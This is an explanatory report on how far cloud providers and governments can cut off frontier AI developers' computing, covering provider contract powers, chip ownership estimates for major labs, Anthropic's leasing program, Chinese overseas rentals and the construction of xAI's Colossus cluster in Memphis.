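# Owned AI clusters and the limits of cloud cutoffs

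## What a cloud cutoff is and what ownership changes

A cloud cutoff occurs when a compute provider denies, suspends or withdraws a customer's access to rented AI hardware, either by its own choice or on a government's order. A compute provider is a firm that makes AI computing hardware available, usually to paying customers and sometimes only to its own AI division. Hyperscalers, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are the largest data center operators. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer and smaller, and rent out mainly AI hardware.

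Cloud cutoffs matter in AI policy because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, needs thousands of specialized chips to train and to run. These chips are called accelerators, and the best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Many developers rent them from cloud providers. A provider can then cut off a dangerous project without the developer's cooperation, either by its own choice or because a regulator wants the project halted.

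An owned cluster is a group of connected accelerators legally owned by the developer that uses them or by the developer's parent company. The developer therefore doesn't rent them from a cloud provider. The owner still buys electricity, spare parts and software from others, may owe money to lenders, and remains subject to the law of the place where the cluster is located. A dedicated lease, which gives a developer exclusive use of chips or a building that another party owns, falls between renting and owning.

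### Renting a cluster

A developer that rents computing capacity gets remote use of machines in someone else's data center. It opens an account, accepts the provider's terms and orders a number of accelerators of a given type, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how providers sell this capacity, either on demand at a price per second or hour, or as a reservation for days or months. The provider's management software assigns servers to the account, and the developer's engineers log in with credentials that the provider recognizes. They load code and data, start their jobs and save the results, usually to storage that the same provider runs.

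On many services, the provider's software sits between the customer and the hardware. Some providers also offer "bare metal" servers, on which the customer runs all the software, but the provider still controls the network.

Small customers accept standard terms, while large ones negotiate. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, for example, has its own exhibits on security standards and data protection. Another CoreWeave master agreement makes the customer responsible for its users' compliance with the order form, an acceptable use policy and a maintenance policy, so one user's misconduct can put the whole company in breach.

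### How a provider cuts a customer off

A cloud cutoff usually begins with the customer's account. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is a fair example of the powers providers keep. Under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend some or all services immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It may also suspend services for late payment, material breach or insolvency. The liability clause is broad because AWS can invoke it without a court ruling or proven harm.

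Once the provider suspends the account, the developer's engineers can no longer reach their servers, and the provider can shut down or disconnect the machines, which ends whatever was running. If a model is already in public use, service stops at once unless the developer has copies elsewhere. During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model, at regular intervals so that they can restart after a fault. A developer cut off during training therefore loses only the work since the last checkpoint, if it can still access the file and has other machines to load it on.

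A provider can also withhold access to that file. When AWS ends an agreement for its own convenience, it leaves the customer's data in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it, but only if the customer has paid every bill. The customer has no such right if AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request. AWS also makes customers responsible for their own backups, so a developer that kept its only checkpoints on AWS storage could lose the model as well as access to the machines.

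*AWS user's data returned*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how AWS suspended and then terminated the account and data of a software engineer named Boudih, apparently after trouble with a third party that paid the bills. AWS said the suspension was standard procedure for accounts that fail verification, but did not explain the quick termination. Boudih got the data back because one AWS employee took up the case. A frontier developer would have lawyers and a dedicated account team, but its cloud provider would control access to its data in the same way.

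The provider's last step is to end the relationship. AWS may terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice, which is a third of the length of a 90-day training run. It may terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be court orders. A provider can also let a reservation expire and sell the capacity to someone else, which is the quietest kind of cutoff and requires no grounds.

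Under these terms, a wrongful cutoff would also cost AWS little. The agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of the service, and caps most other damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer of Meta's size can bargain for longer notice and narrower grounds for a cutoff, but whatever it negotiates, the provider keeps physical control of the machines and can still switch them off if it is willing to breach the contract or has a lawful order to stop.

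### Compute providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments deliberately use this control. They modeled their proposal on banking law, which requires banks to identify customers, keep records and block suspicious transfers. Compute providers would similarly secure AI systems against theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what large customers report, and enforce the rules against violators.

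Under their scheme, a provider could enforce the rules with varying severity. It could refuse to supply computing above a set amount until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. It could slow or limit a suspicious workload while officials investigate, turn off that one workload, or withdraw all access and report the customer. The provider might act on information from a law enforcement agency instead of its own checks.

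Heim and colleagues rate account-level enforcement as highly feasible, because providers already have physical and software control over their hardware and use it routinely. Cutting off a particular model is much harder than cutting off its developer, because a provider normally cannot see its customers' code or data and so cannot tell an approved model from a forbidden one.

The scheme that Heim and colleagues propose had little legal basis when they wrote. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 and the rules the Commerce Department proposed under it would have let the government make providers restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. Neither would have let it stop an American developer's training run, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a conceptual model and leave much of the legal work open,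 especially across borders. Someone would still have to write the rules on when a developer may use computing at a given scale, set up channels between providers and regulators, and divide authority between them.

They did anticipate developers that supply their own computing. Their definition of a compute provider includes companies that use their data centers only for their own work, and they insist that a technology company should not escape the rules by labeling its use "internal provisions" or by declining to call itself a customer. This scope is sound, because exempting in-house computing would favor the firms with the most of it.

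However, coverage does not supply an independent party to carry out the stop. If the provider is the developer's own data center division, an order to cut off the customer is an order to the company to halt its own work. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that provider and developer then share an interest in fast progress and have a motive to collude on false reports, which weakens both verification and enforcement. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections by the regulator, and rules like those for corporations that own banks. They would also tie compliance to an operating license or to the supply of advanced chips. But an inspector can only discover a violation, and a chip embargo leaves the installed chips running. To stop work at an owned cluster, a government has to compel the owner or act through some other supplier that the owner cannot do without.

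### Who can withdraw each part of a cluster

Finding such a supplier means examining what the cluster depends on. The accelerators need a building, power, a network, technicians to replace failed parts, and software that the chipmaker and others maintain. The table lists who, apart from a government, could withdraw each of these.

| Layer | Cloud rental | Dedicated lease | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
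| Chips | Compute provider | Chip owner | Secured lender, if any |
| Building | Compute provider or its landlord | Landlord | Secured lender, if any |
| Power | Compute provider, landlord or utility | Landlord or utility | Utility, or fuel supplier for on-site generation |
| Network | Compute provider or telecom carrier | Chip owner, landlord or telecom carrier | Telecom carrier, for outside links only |
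| Operating staff | Compute provider | Chip owner or contractor | Contractor, if any |
| Software and support | Compute provider, chipmaker or software vendor | Chipmaker, software vendor or chip owner | Chipmaker or software vendor |

Under cloud rental, the same party appears in every row, and it can act within minutes through an account system it uses every day. The middle column covers a wide range of deals. A developer may own its chips and lease only the building, in which case the landlord can lock it out but can't revoke its logins. Or it may lease chips from a company that also operates them, which leaves it nearly as exposed to a cutoff as a cloud customer, though its contract is longer.

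Full ownership does not completely remove any of these dependencies, but it changes what happens when an outside party withdraws. A lender normally has to wait for a default before it can act. If a carrier cuts the outside links, the cluster is isolated, but a training run can continue if its data is already on site. If a chipmaker ends support, the chips still work, and the harm builds up as parts fail and software ages. Only a loss of power stops everything at once, and an owner with its own turbines may not depend on the utility for power.

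### How large a cluster has to be

Whether many actors could own a cluster depends on how much hardware they need. The reference cluster, used here as an example, can complete a training run of 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) in 90 days.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. No cluster reaches the rated speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations is the model FLOP utilization, or MFU, and 40% is a reasonable value for a well-run cluster. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. One chip therefore performs

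10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

and 10^26 divided by 3.1 × 10^21 gives about 32,000 chips. Other accelerators can take the H100's place, and analysts add up mixed fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one H100.

A comment under the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* puts the power draw of 200,000 H100s at about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, the reference cluster draws 48 megawatts, within a working range of 45 to 50. That is about the average demand of 40,000 American homes.

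The figure of 32,000 chips is a middle estimate, good to within a factor of two, because it depends on assumptions about utilization and chip speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same 90-day run would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. The lower utilization alone raises the count only to about 38,000. The rest of the gap implies a chip speed nearer 6 × 10^14 operations per second, well below the H100's rating. The LessWrong commenter, however, thinks that frontier developers now train mainly in an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. With utilization unchanged, that would reduce the 32,000 estimate to about 16,000.

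### Why 10^26 operations

The figure of 10^26 operations first became prominent as a legal threshold when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above it. In 2023 no existing model had reached it. It now describes work at or near the frontier, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article on how to pace AI development, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarized the disclosure. The operations counted include the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's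 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. The commenter under *my picture of the present in ai* guessed about 10^27 operations for Mythos, which would take 320,000 H100s and close to 500 megawatts at the reference cluster's settings. Nesov also reasoned that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and training methods have since become three times as efficient, a newcomer would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both are outsiders' estimates, but with Kaplan's disclosure they suggest that a reference cluster could train a model close to the best of 2026 if its owner had methods as good as Anthropic's. That condition is hard to meet, because Kaplan credits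 the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, and a developer with weaker methods would need more chips for the same result.

Training size is an imperfect measure of danger for the same reason. Better methods extract more ability from each operation, and reinforcement learning can add ability that measures of initial training do not capture. In Kaplan's data, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, scored nearly the same on the usual measure of initial training but rose from 130 to 133 to 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. In remarks reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models on its own, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. A run of that size needs only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days and roughly 5 megawatts.

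This also weakens one of the arguments for policing developers through the cloud. Heim and colleagues expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above current models, a developer trying to hide a next-generation run below it would have to split the run across more than ten providers, which would be slow and hard to conceal. A developer that can build a frontier model below the threshold does not need to split the run at all. Heim and colleagues did foresee that better algorithms would force regulators to revise the threshold. Lowering it would make hiding a run somewhat harder again, but it would also mean watching many more customers.

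Running a finished model also takes accelerators, so the available computing power limits how many copies can run and how fast. A cloud cutoff can therefore still hurt a developer that trained its model on its own chips but rents the capacity to serve the public. A developer that has no customers and wants the model for its own research or operations is much less exposed, because it can run the model on the 32,000 chips that trained it.

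## Which frontier developers own their computing

Of the five American developers with the most computing power, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX) mainly use chips their companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. The most detailed public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps one dataset on who owns AI chips and another on who uses them.

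### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An article on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for the other four: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

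The remaining 29% is nearly 6 million H100e. Neoclouds probably hold the largest part, though Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners. Other owners include Chinese companies, state-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. This is enough hardware for about 180 reference clusters, but many of the chips are in much smaller groups.

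Companies rarely publish their chip purchases, so Epoch AI starts from what chipmakers sold and divides it among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that a handful of very large customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that revenue using analysts' estimates, then checks whether each buyer's share fits its reported capital spending. By this estimate, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 13%. Epoch assigns all TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. It plans to revisit that assumption for later periods, because the chip company Broadcom intends to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

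Epoch doesn't use a strict legal definition of ownership. If outside investors own part of a developer's data center, often through a company created for the purpose, Epoch may still list the chips under the developer's name. It always counts chips that a lab rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. The dataset is therefore a good guide to which developers depend on a cloud provider, but it can overstate how much the others own outright.

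### Who uses them

The second dataset covers the capacity that each developer has for research, training and running finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
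| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

Even SpaceXAI, in fifth place, had about 19 times the capacity of the reference cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher estimate of SpaceXAI's capacity, 635,000 H100e, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

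The OpenAI estimate is based on the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converts that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold and the power that each type of server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million H100e.

Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, a competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. Known sites also support a total near 1 million H100e, since Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which mainly serves Anthropic, alone held about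 470,000.

Epoch AI has only partial figures for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts cited in Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If those forecasts hold, the two developers that own the least computing will have roughly tripled or quadrupled their capacity in a year.

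### Google and SpaceXAI

At the end of 2025, Google had about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Only about 70% of this fleet was running, because chips take weeks or months to install after a sale. Google's chief financial officer says about half of the company's AI computing serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind gets 35% of that half, mostly to run Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind would then have 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e.

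The two percentages are largely guesswork, which is why DeepMind's range is so wide. This uncertainty about how Google divides its chips hardly affects the question of who could cut DeepMind off. Google can decide internally to give DeepMind more capacity, as far as its contracts with cloud customers allow.

Google does rent some capacity. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. Epoch presumes these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, less than 6% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

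SpaceXAI depends on two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. They held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly nine-tenths of the computing SpaceXAI used. The rest came from smaller sites and cloud providers. Oracle supplied the 20,000 H100s that trained the Grok 2 model in 2024, and SpaceXAI may still be renting them. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its computing, although Epoch AI notes that other parties jointly own some of its data centers.

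By mid-2026 the two campuses had grown to about 1.4 million H100e. SpaceX had also begun leasing capacity to Anthropic and others, which left about 1.1 million H100e for SpaceXAI. The company kept its own frontier work on its own hardware. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), places the training of Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

### Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, four-fifths of it in Nvidia chips and the rest in AMD chips. About 1.7 million was in operation. Epoch AI estimates that about half of that served Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's frontier models, and the rest served the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users. Meta has never published the split, and Epoch considers any share for the lab from a third to four-fifths plausible.

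Despite the size of its own fleet, Meta began signing large cloud contracts in the second half of 2025. The known ones are with CoreWeave ($14.2 billion through 2031), Google ($10 billion over six years) and Nebius ($3 billion over five years). A $20 billion deal with Oracle has been reported but not confirmed. Little of this capacity was available by December. Epoch's central estimate is that Meta was then renting the equivalent of 91,000 H100 chips, with a range from zero to 279,000, so Meta probably owned about nine-tenths of the computing its lab used.

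That proportion has probably fallen since. Together the contracts are worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year at their full rate. At the price Epoch assumes for Meta, $1.34 per H100e-hour, this would pay for roughly 640,000 H100e. Meta's lab was using about 890,000 H100e of the company's own at the end of 2025. Meta signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026. A cloud cutoff could now take away a large part of the lab's capacity, but the company would still have a working fleet more than 50 times the size of the reference cluster.

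Ownership is also less clear at Meta's newest sites than the company totals suggest. Its best-known projects are Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana. Epoch AI counts chips by company, not by site, so its data don't show how much of the equipment at Prometheus belongs to Meta. Hyperion will have more than one owner, according to Epoch AI. A co-owner has a legal interest in the site but may have no part in running the machines, so Hyperion falls somewhere between an owned cluster and a dedicated lease.

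### OpenAI

OpenAI probably used more computing than any other developer at the end of 2025, but it owned almost none of it. In its September 2026 documentation, Epoch AI still described virtually all of OpenAI's capacity as belonging to its cloud partners. The main partners are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and OpenAI has also signed with Google and, in February 2026, with Amazon. Having several providers makes it harder for any one of them to stop OpenAI completely, but each can still withdraw its own share.

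Epoch AI treats Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers, as capacity that Oracle provides and OpenAI rents. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, was the only Stargate site operating when Epoch wrote its documentation. According to Epoch, Oracle has told investors that the vast majority of its capital spending goes to computing equipment because it leases its data centers instead of building them. If Stargate follows this pattern, Oracle owns the chips, a landlord owns the buildings, and OpenAI owns neither.

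There are some signs that OpenAI wants more control over its computing. It has made deals to use AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and a custom chip from Broadcom. These would make it less dependent on Nvidia, but they don't change who owns the cluster unless OpenAI also buys the hardware. A September investor note from 22V Research (2026) reports that OpenAI is pursuing direct leasing, as Anthropic does. The note is thin evidence for a shift of this size. Even if it is right, OpenAI would still rely on outside owners, in this case landlords and chip lessors.

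Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on machines OpenAI doesn't control. This service may use up to a quarter as much computing capacity as OpenAI's entire fleet. Microsoft could keep running the copies it already has even if it stopped renting computers to OpenAI, so a cutoff aimed at OpenAI's research would not necessarily take its existing models out of use.

### Anthropic Direct

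Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in arranging capacity outside the big clouds, as its October 2026 stock market filing describes. Most of its computing still comes from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon and Google, with Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX as further suppliers. The filing warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, could put their own computing needs first, and may learn about its business from its orders. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started a program called Anthropic Direct.

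Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partner companies secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing it needs. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. On those terms, the arrangement is a dedicated lease, because other companies own the buildings and chips. Forlini nonetheless calls it "essentially standing up its own data centers".

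The filing's accounts confirm that Anthropic owns little. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). At the end of June, it had committed to about $321.4 billion in future rent on signed leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier and more than 650 times its capital spending in the half-year. The capital spending was also small compared with the $8.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the same six months.

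Anthropic secures data center space first, then arranges for accelerators once the space is nearly ready. Its models run on TPUs, Trainium chips, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it can fill a building with whichever it can get. The first facility under the program opened in 2026. According to the filing, Fluidstack provides development and operating services.

Several other companies own or will own the sites:

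- The data center company TeraWulf has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
- Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that Macquarie (2026) announced in August, will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie's funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own it.
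- The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early talks on up to 1 gigawatt from a developer in which the investment firm Apollo holds a majority.

The program moves most layers of a cluster from the cloud providers to a range of other firms. Lessors own the chips, and the leases on Broadcom equipment run for five years. The buildings belong to developers and investment funds. Power comes through dedicated arrangements, some lasting 20 years, and some planned sites will generate it from natural gas, with Anthropic paying for the fuel. Contractors such as Fluidstack operate the machines.

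At these sites, Amazon or Google could not stop Anthropic's work by suspending an account. A site operator might still be able to stop it, since it has physical access to the machines, and a government could order the operator, the landlord or the owner of the chips to do so. Anthropic is therefore safer than it was from a competitor's commercial decision, but not much safer from a government prepared to approach several companies at once. Some cloud providers are also still involved, because they have supported part of the construction with capital or credit.

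Anthropic still relies on the cloud. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, summarizes the amended filing of November 2, in which the company's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone had risen to $121.3 billion, almost as much as the five-year rent for Anthropic Direct. The company expects Anthropic Direct to make up a growing share of its computing, so its exposure to the big clouds should fall gradually over several years.

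### Chinese developers

Chinese developers own computing at home and rent it abroad, and the risk of a cutoff is very different for each. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Most of these chips are probably in China, where no American cloud provider can switch them off. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of China's AI computing, measured by rated speed, after tighter American export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

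It is unclear how much of this capacity belongs to any one developer. Epoch groups all buyers in mainland China together, including companies that don't build frontier models, and its estimates of use cover only American developers so far, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Some of the capacity belongs to firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which both build models and rent out computers. A smaller Chinese developer can therefore be a customer of a Chinese cloud provider, exposed to that provider or the Chinese government as OpenAI is exposed to Microsoft and the US government.

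The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024, though with wide uncertainty. If that is right, smugglers brought in about enough chips in one year for three reference clusters. That is too few to change the balance with the American hyperscalers, but it could substantially increase the number of actors able to own a cluster of that size.

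The figure also leaves out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each B200 provides somewhat more computing power than two H100s, so the contract gives Tencent roughly the capacity of the reference cluster. Many such customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. American law permitted these rentals as of May 2026, and they are the part of Chinese AI development that a cloud cutoff could affect.

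Tan also describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, INF Tech had access to nearly 6,000 H100e, around a sixth of the reference cluster. That is more than the 3,200 H100e needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 operations, the lower threshold that Anthropic now recommends. The gap is therefore narrower than Tan suggests in calling the number of chips orders of magnitude too small for training a new frontier model.

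## How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

In early 2024 xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, was less than a year old and rented chips from Oracle to train its models. By September it was running about 100,000 H100s at its first site, Colossus 1, a converted factory in Memphis, Tennessee. That is three times as many as the reference cluster needs. Colossus 1 is the best evidence of how quickly a developer can move from renting hardware to running its own. The company's figure of 122 days is credible for the work it covers, but it excludes the time spent finding a site, buying the chips and setting up a permanent power supply.

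### What the 122 days cover

Elon Musk, xAI's founder, announced on September 2, 2024 that Colossus had come online that weekend and had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). That would mean work began around May 2, and xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute* also dates the groundbreaking to May. Nvidia (2024) repeated the 122-day figure that October for the building and the computer together, but it is not an independent source, because it sold xAI the chips and took joint credit for the construction.

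xAI already had the building by May. It had leased the factory, where Electrolux once made household appliances, since March 22, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, an account based largely on company filings and public records. Hetzner writes that xAI chose the site only in June, which is probably when the public heard of it. Measured AI also has Colossus operating in July, not September. Counting 122 days from the start of the lease leads to July 22, so the figure could instead run from the lease to the first training. xAI's page gives only months, which leaves both readings open.

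The table puts the main steps in order. The turbine count comes from Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from a Democratic congressman.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2024 | Lease on the factory begins | Measured AI |
| May 2024 | Groundbreaking | xAI |
| June 12, 2024 | At least 16 gas turbines on site | Pallone |
| July 2024 | Colossus begins operating, by one account | Measured AI |
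| About September 1, 2024 | 100,000 H100s online | Hetzner |
| November 7, 2024 | Approval of 150 megawatts from the grid | Measured AI |
| February 2025 | Expansion to about 200,000 chips complete | xAI |
| May 1, 2025 | The 150 megawatts become available | Measured AI |
| February 11, 2026 | Approval of up to 150 megawatts more | Measured AI |

The often-quoted figure of 19 days covers a shorter part of the project, which Nvidia defines as the time from the first rack of servers reaching the floor to the start of training. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* treats it as the time xAI took to install all 100,000 chips, and cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, comparing it with a normal four years. Nvidia's definition does not require all the chips to have been in place. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, an account of visits to the site, describes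 four halls of 25,000 chips each, so training could have started in one hall while crews were still filling the others.

xAI says it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. On its own timeline, however, groundbreaking to full scale took 276 days, which is 62 more than the two phases add up to. If the expansion ended at the start of February 2025, the 92 days began in early November. Yet Nvidia described the doubling as under way on October 28, and ServeTheHome saw expansion work during its tour. The count therefore probably starts at some later point, such as the arrival of the new servers. The final size is also approximate, because xAI's page gives both 200,000 and 180,000 chips.

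### How xAI saved time

Builders had quoted xAI 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to R&D World. xAI's page lists only the 24-month figure. The company turned to existing buildings instead, and the Electrolux plant had 785,000 square feet of floor space and an industrial power connection of about 15 megawatts. Accounts of how much power the connection delivered in the first summer go as low as 8 megawatts.

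At the reference cluster's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 15 megawatts would run 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s xAI planned. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, put the full requirement at up to 150 megawatts, which is consistent with that rate. xAI supplied most of the remaining power with rented gas turbines, which arrive on trailers and need no grid connection. The 16 turbines mentioned in Pallone's letter could generate 105 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 chips.

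Cooling could also have delayed the conversion, since a factory has no equipment to remove the heat from thousands of servers. xAI put most of this equipment inside the racks. Water flows through metal plates on the chips, and a water-cooled coil in the rack's rear door absorbs the remaining heat. The racks add almost no heat to the room, so xAI did not have to install air conditioning for whole halls. It still needed outdoor chillers to cool the returning water, and R&D World reports that it leased a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States.

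A large training run also puts an unusual strain on generators. The chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power demand rises and falls together within milliseconds. Musk has described swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. To steady the load on the generators, xAI placed Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers, between the power supply and the servers. The batteries discharge during the peaks and recharge during the dips. ServeTheHome photographed Megapacks still awaiting installation when the first 100,000 chips were already running, so xAI added at least some of them after that point.

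Suppliers provided staff as well as parts. ServeTheHome, whose tour was sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, describes a surge of experts from different vendors working side by side. Crews reportedly worked around the clock. They had many faults to fix, including mismatched firmware and bad cables, according to R&D World. xAI also had a head start on chips. Hetzner reports that xAI took some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

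### Was it really six times faster?

The sixfold difference between the quoted 24 months and xAI's 122 days compares different projects. The quotes were for new construction, which xAI skipped, and xAI also postponed the permanent power supply. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that sells power to MLGW, approved the first 150 megawatts two months after Musk's announcement. That power became available 13 months after the lease began.

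By then Colossus had twice as many chips. TVA approved the second 150 megawatts almost 23 months after the lease began, so building Colossus with enough grid power for all its chips would have taken about as long as the builders had said. xAI gained the use of its chips in the meantime.

TVA supplies grid power on the condition that xAI cut its demand by 50% to 80% when the grid is under stress, usually for two to four hours at a time and for no more than 96 hours a year. If xAI refuses, the utility can charge penalties and ultimately withhold the power. But Colossus can keep running through such a cut on its batteries and turbines, so the utility has less leverage over the site even though it is connected to the grid.

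### The permit dispute in Memphis

xAI's first turbines ran without air permits. Turbines of this kind emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and an aerial survey by the Southern Environmental Law Center counted about 35 of them on March 31, 2025. Together they could generate 421 megawatts. The group called the site the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in Memphis, and demanded an order to stop and penalties of $25,000 a day.

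Residents had objected from the start. Hetzner reports that they were alarmed at how hastily city officials had agreed to the project and concerned about its use of power and water. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that opposition grew strongest in the mostly Black neighborhoods nearby. xAI had presented the turbines as temporary and began removing them around May 2025, when the grid connection came into service.

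Local regulators eventually gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of about 247 megawatts. The permit requires pollution controls and limits the site to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The objections may have led to cleaner equipment, but they did not delay Colossus, which had been running for at least eight months and had doubled in size by the time xAI began removing the temporary turbines.

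### Colossus 2

xAI used the same method for its second site, with a much larger power plant. On February 26, 2025, it bought a warehouse of about 1 million square feet in Memphis and two adjacent properties for $79.9 million. In July it bought a former Duke Energy power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and in August it began installing trailer-mounted turbines there. Private lines carry the electricity to Memphis. MLGW supplies Colossus 2 with only about half a megawatt, for general services.

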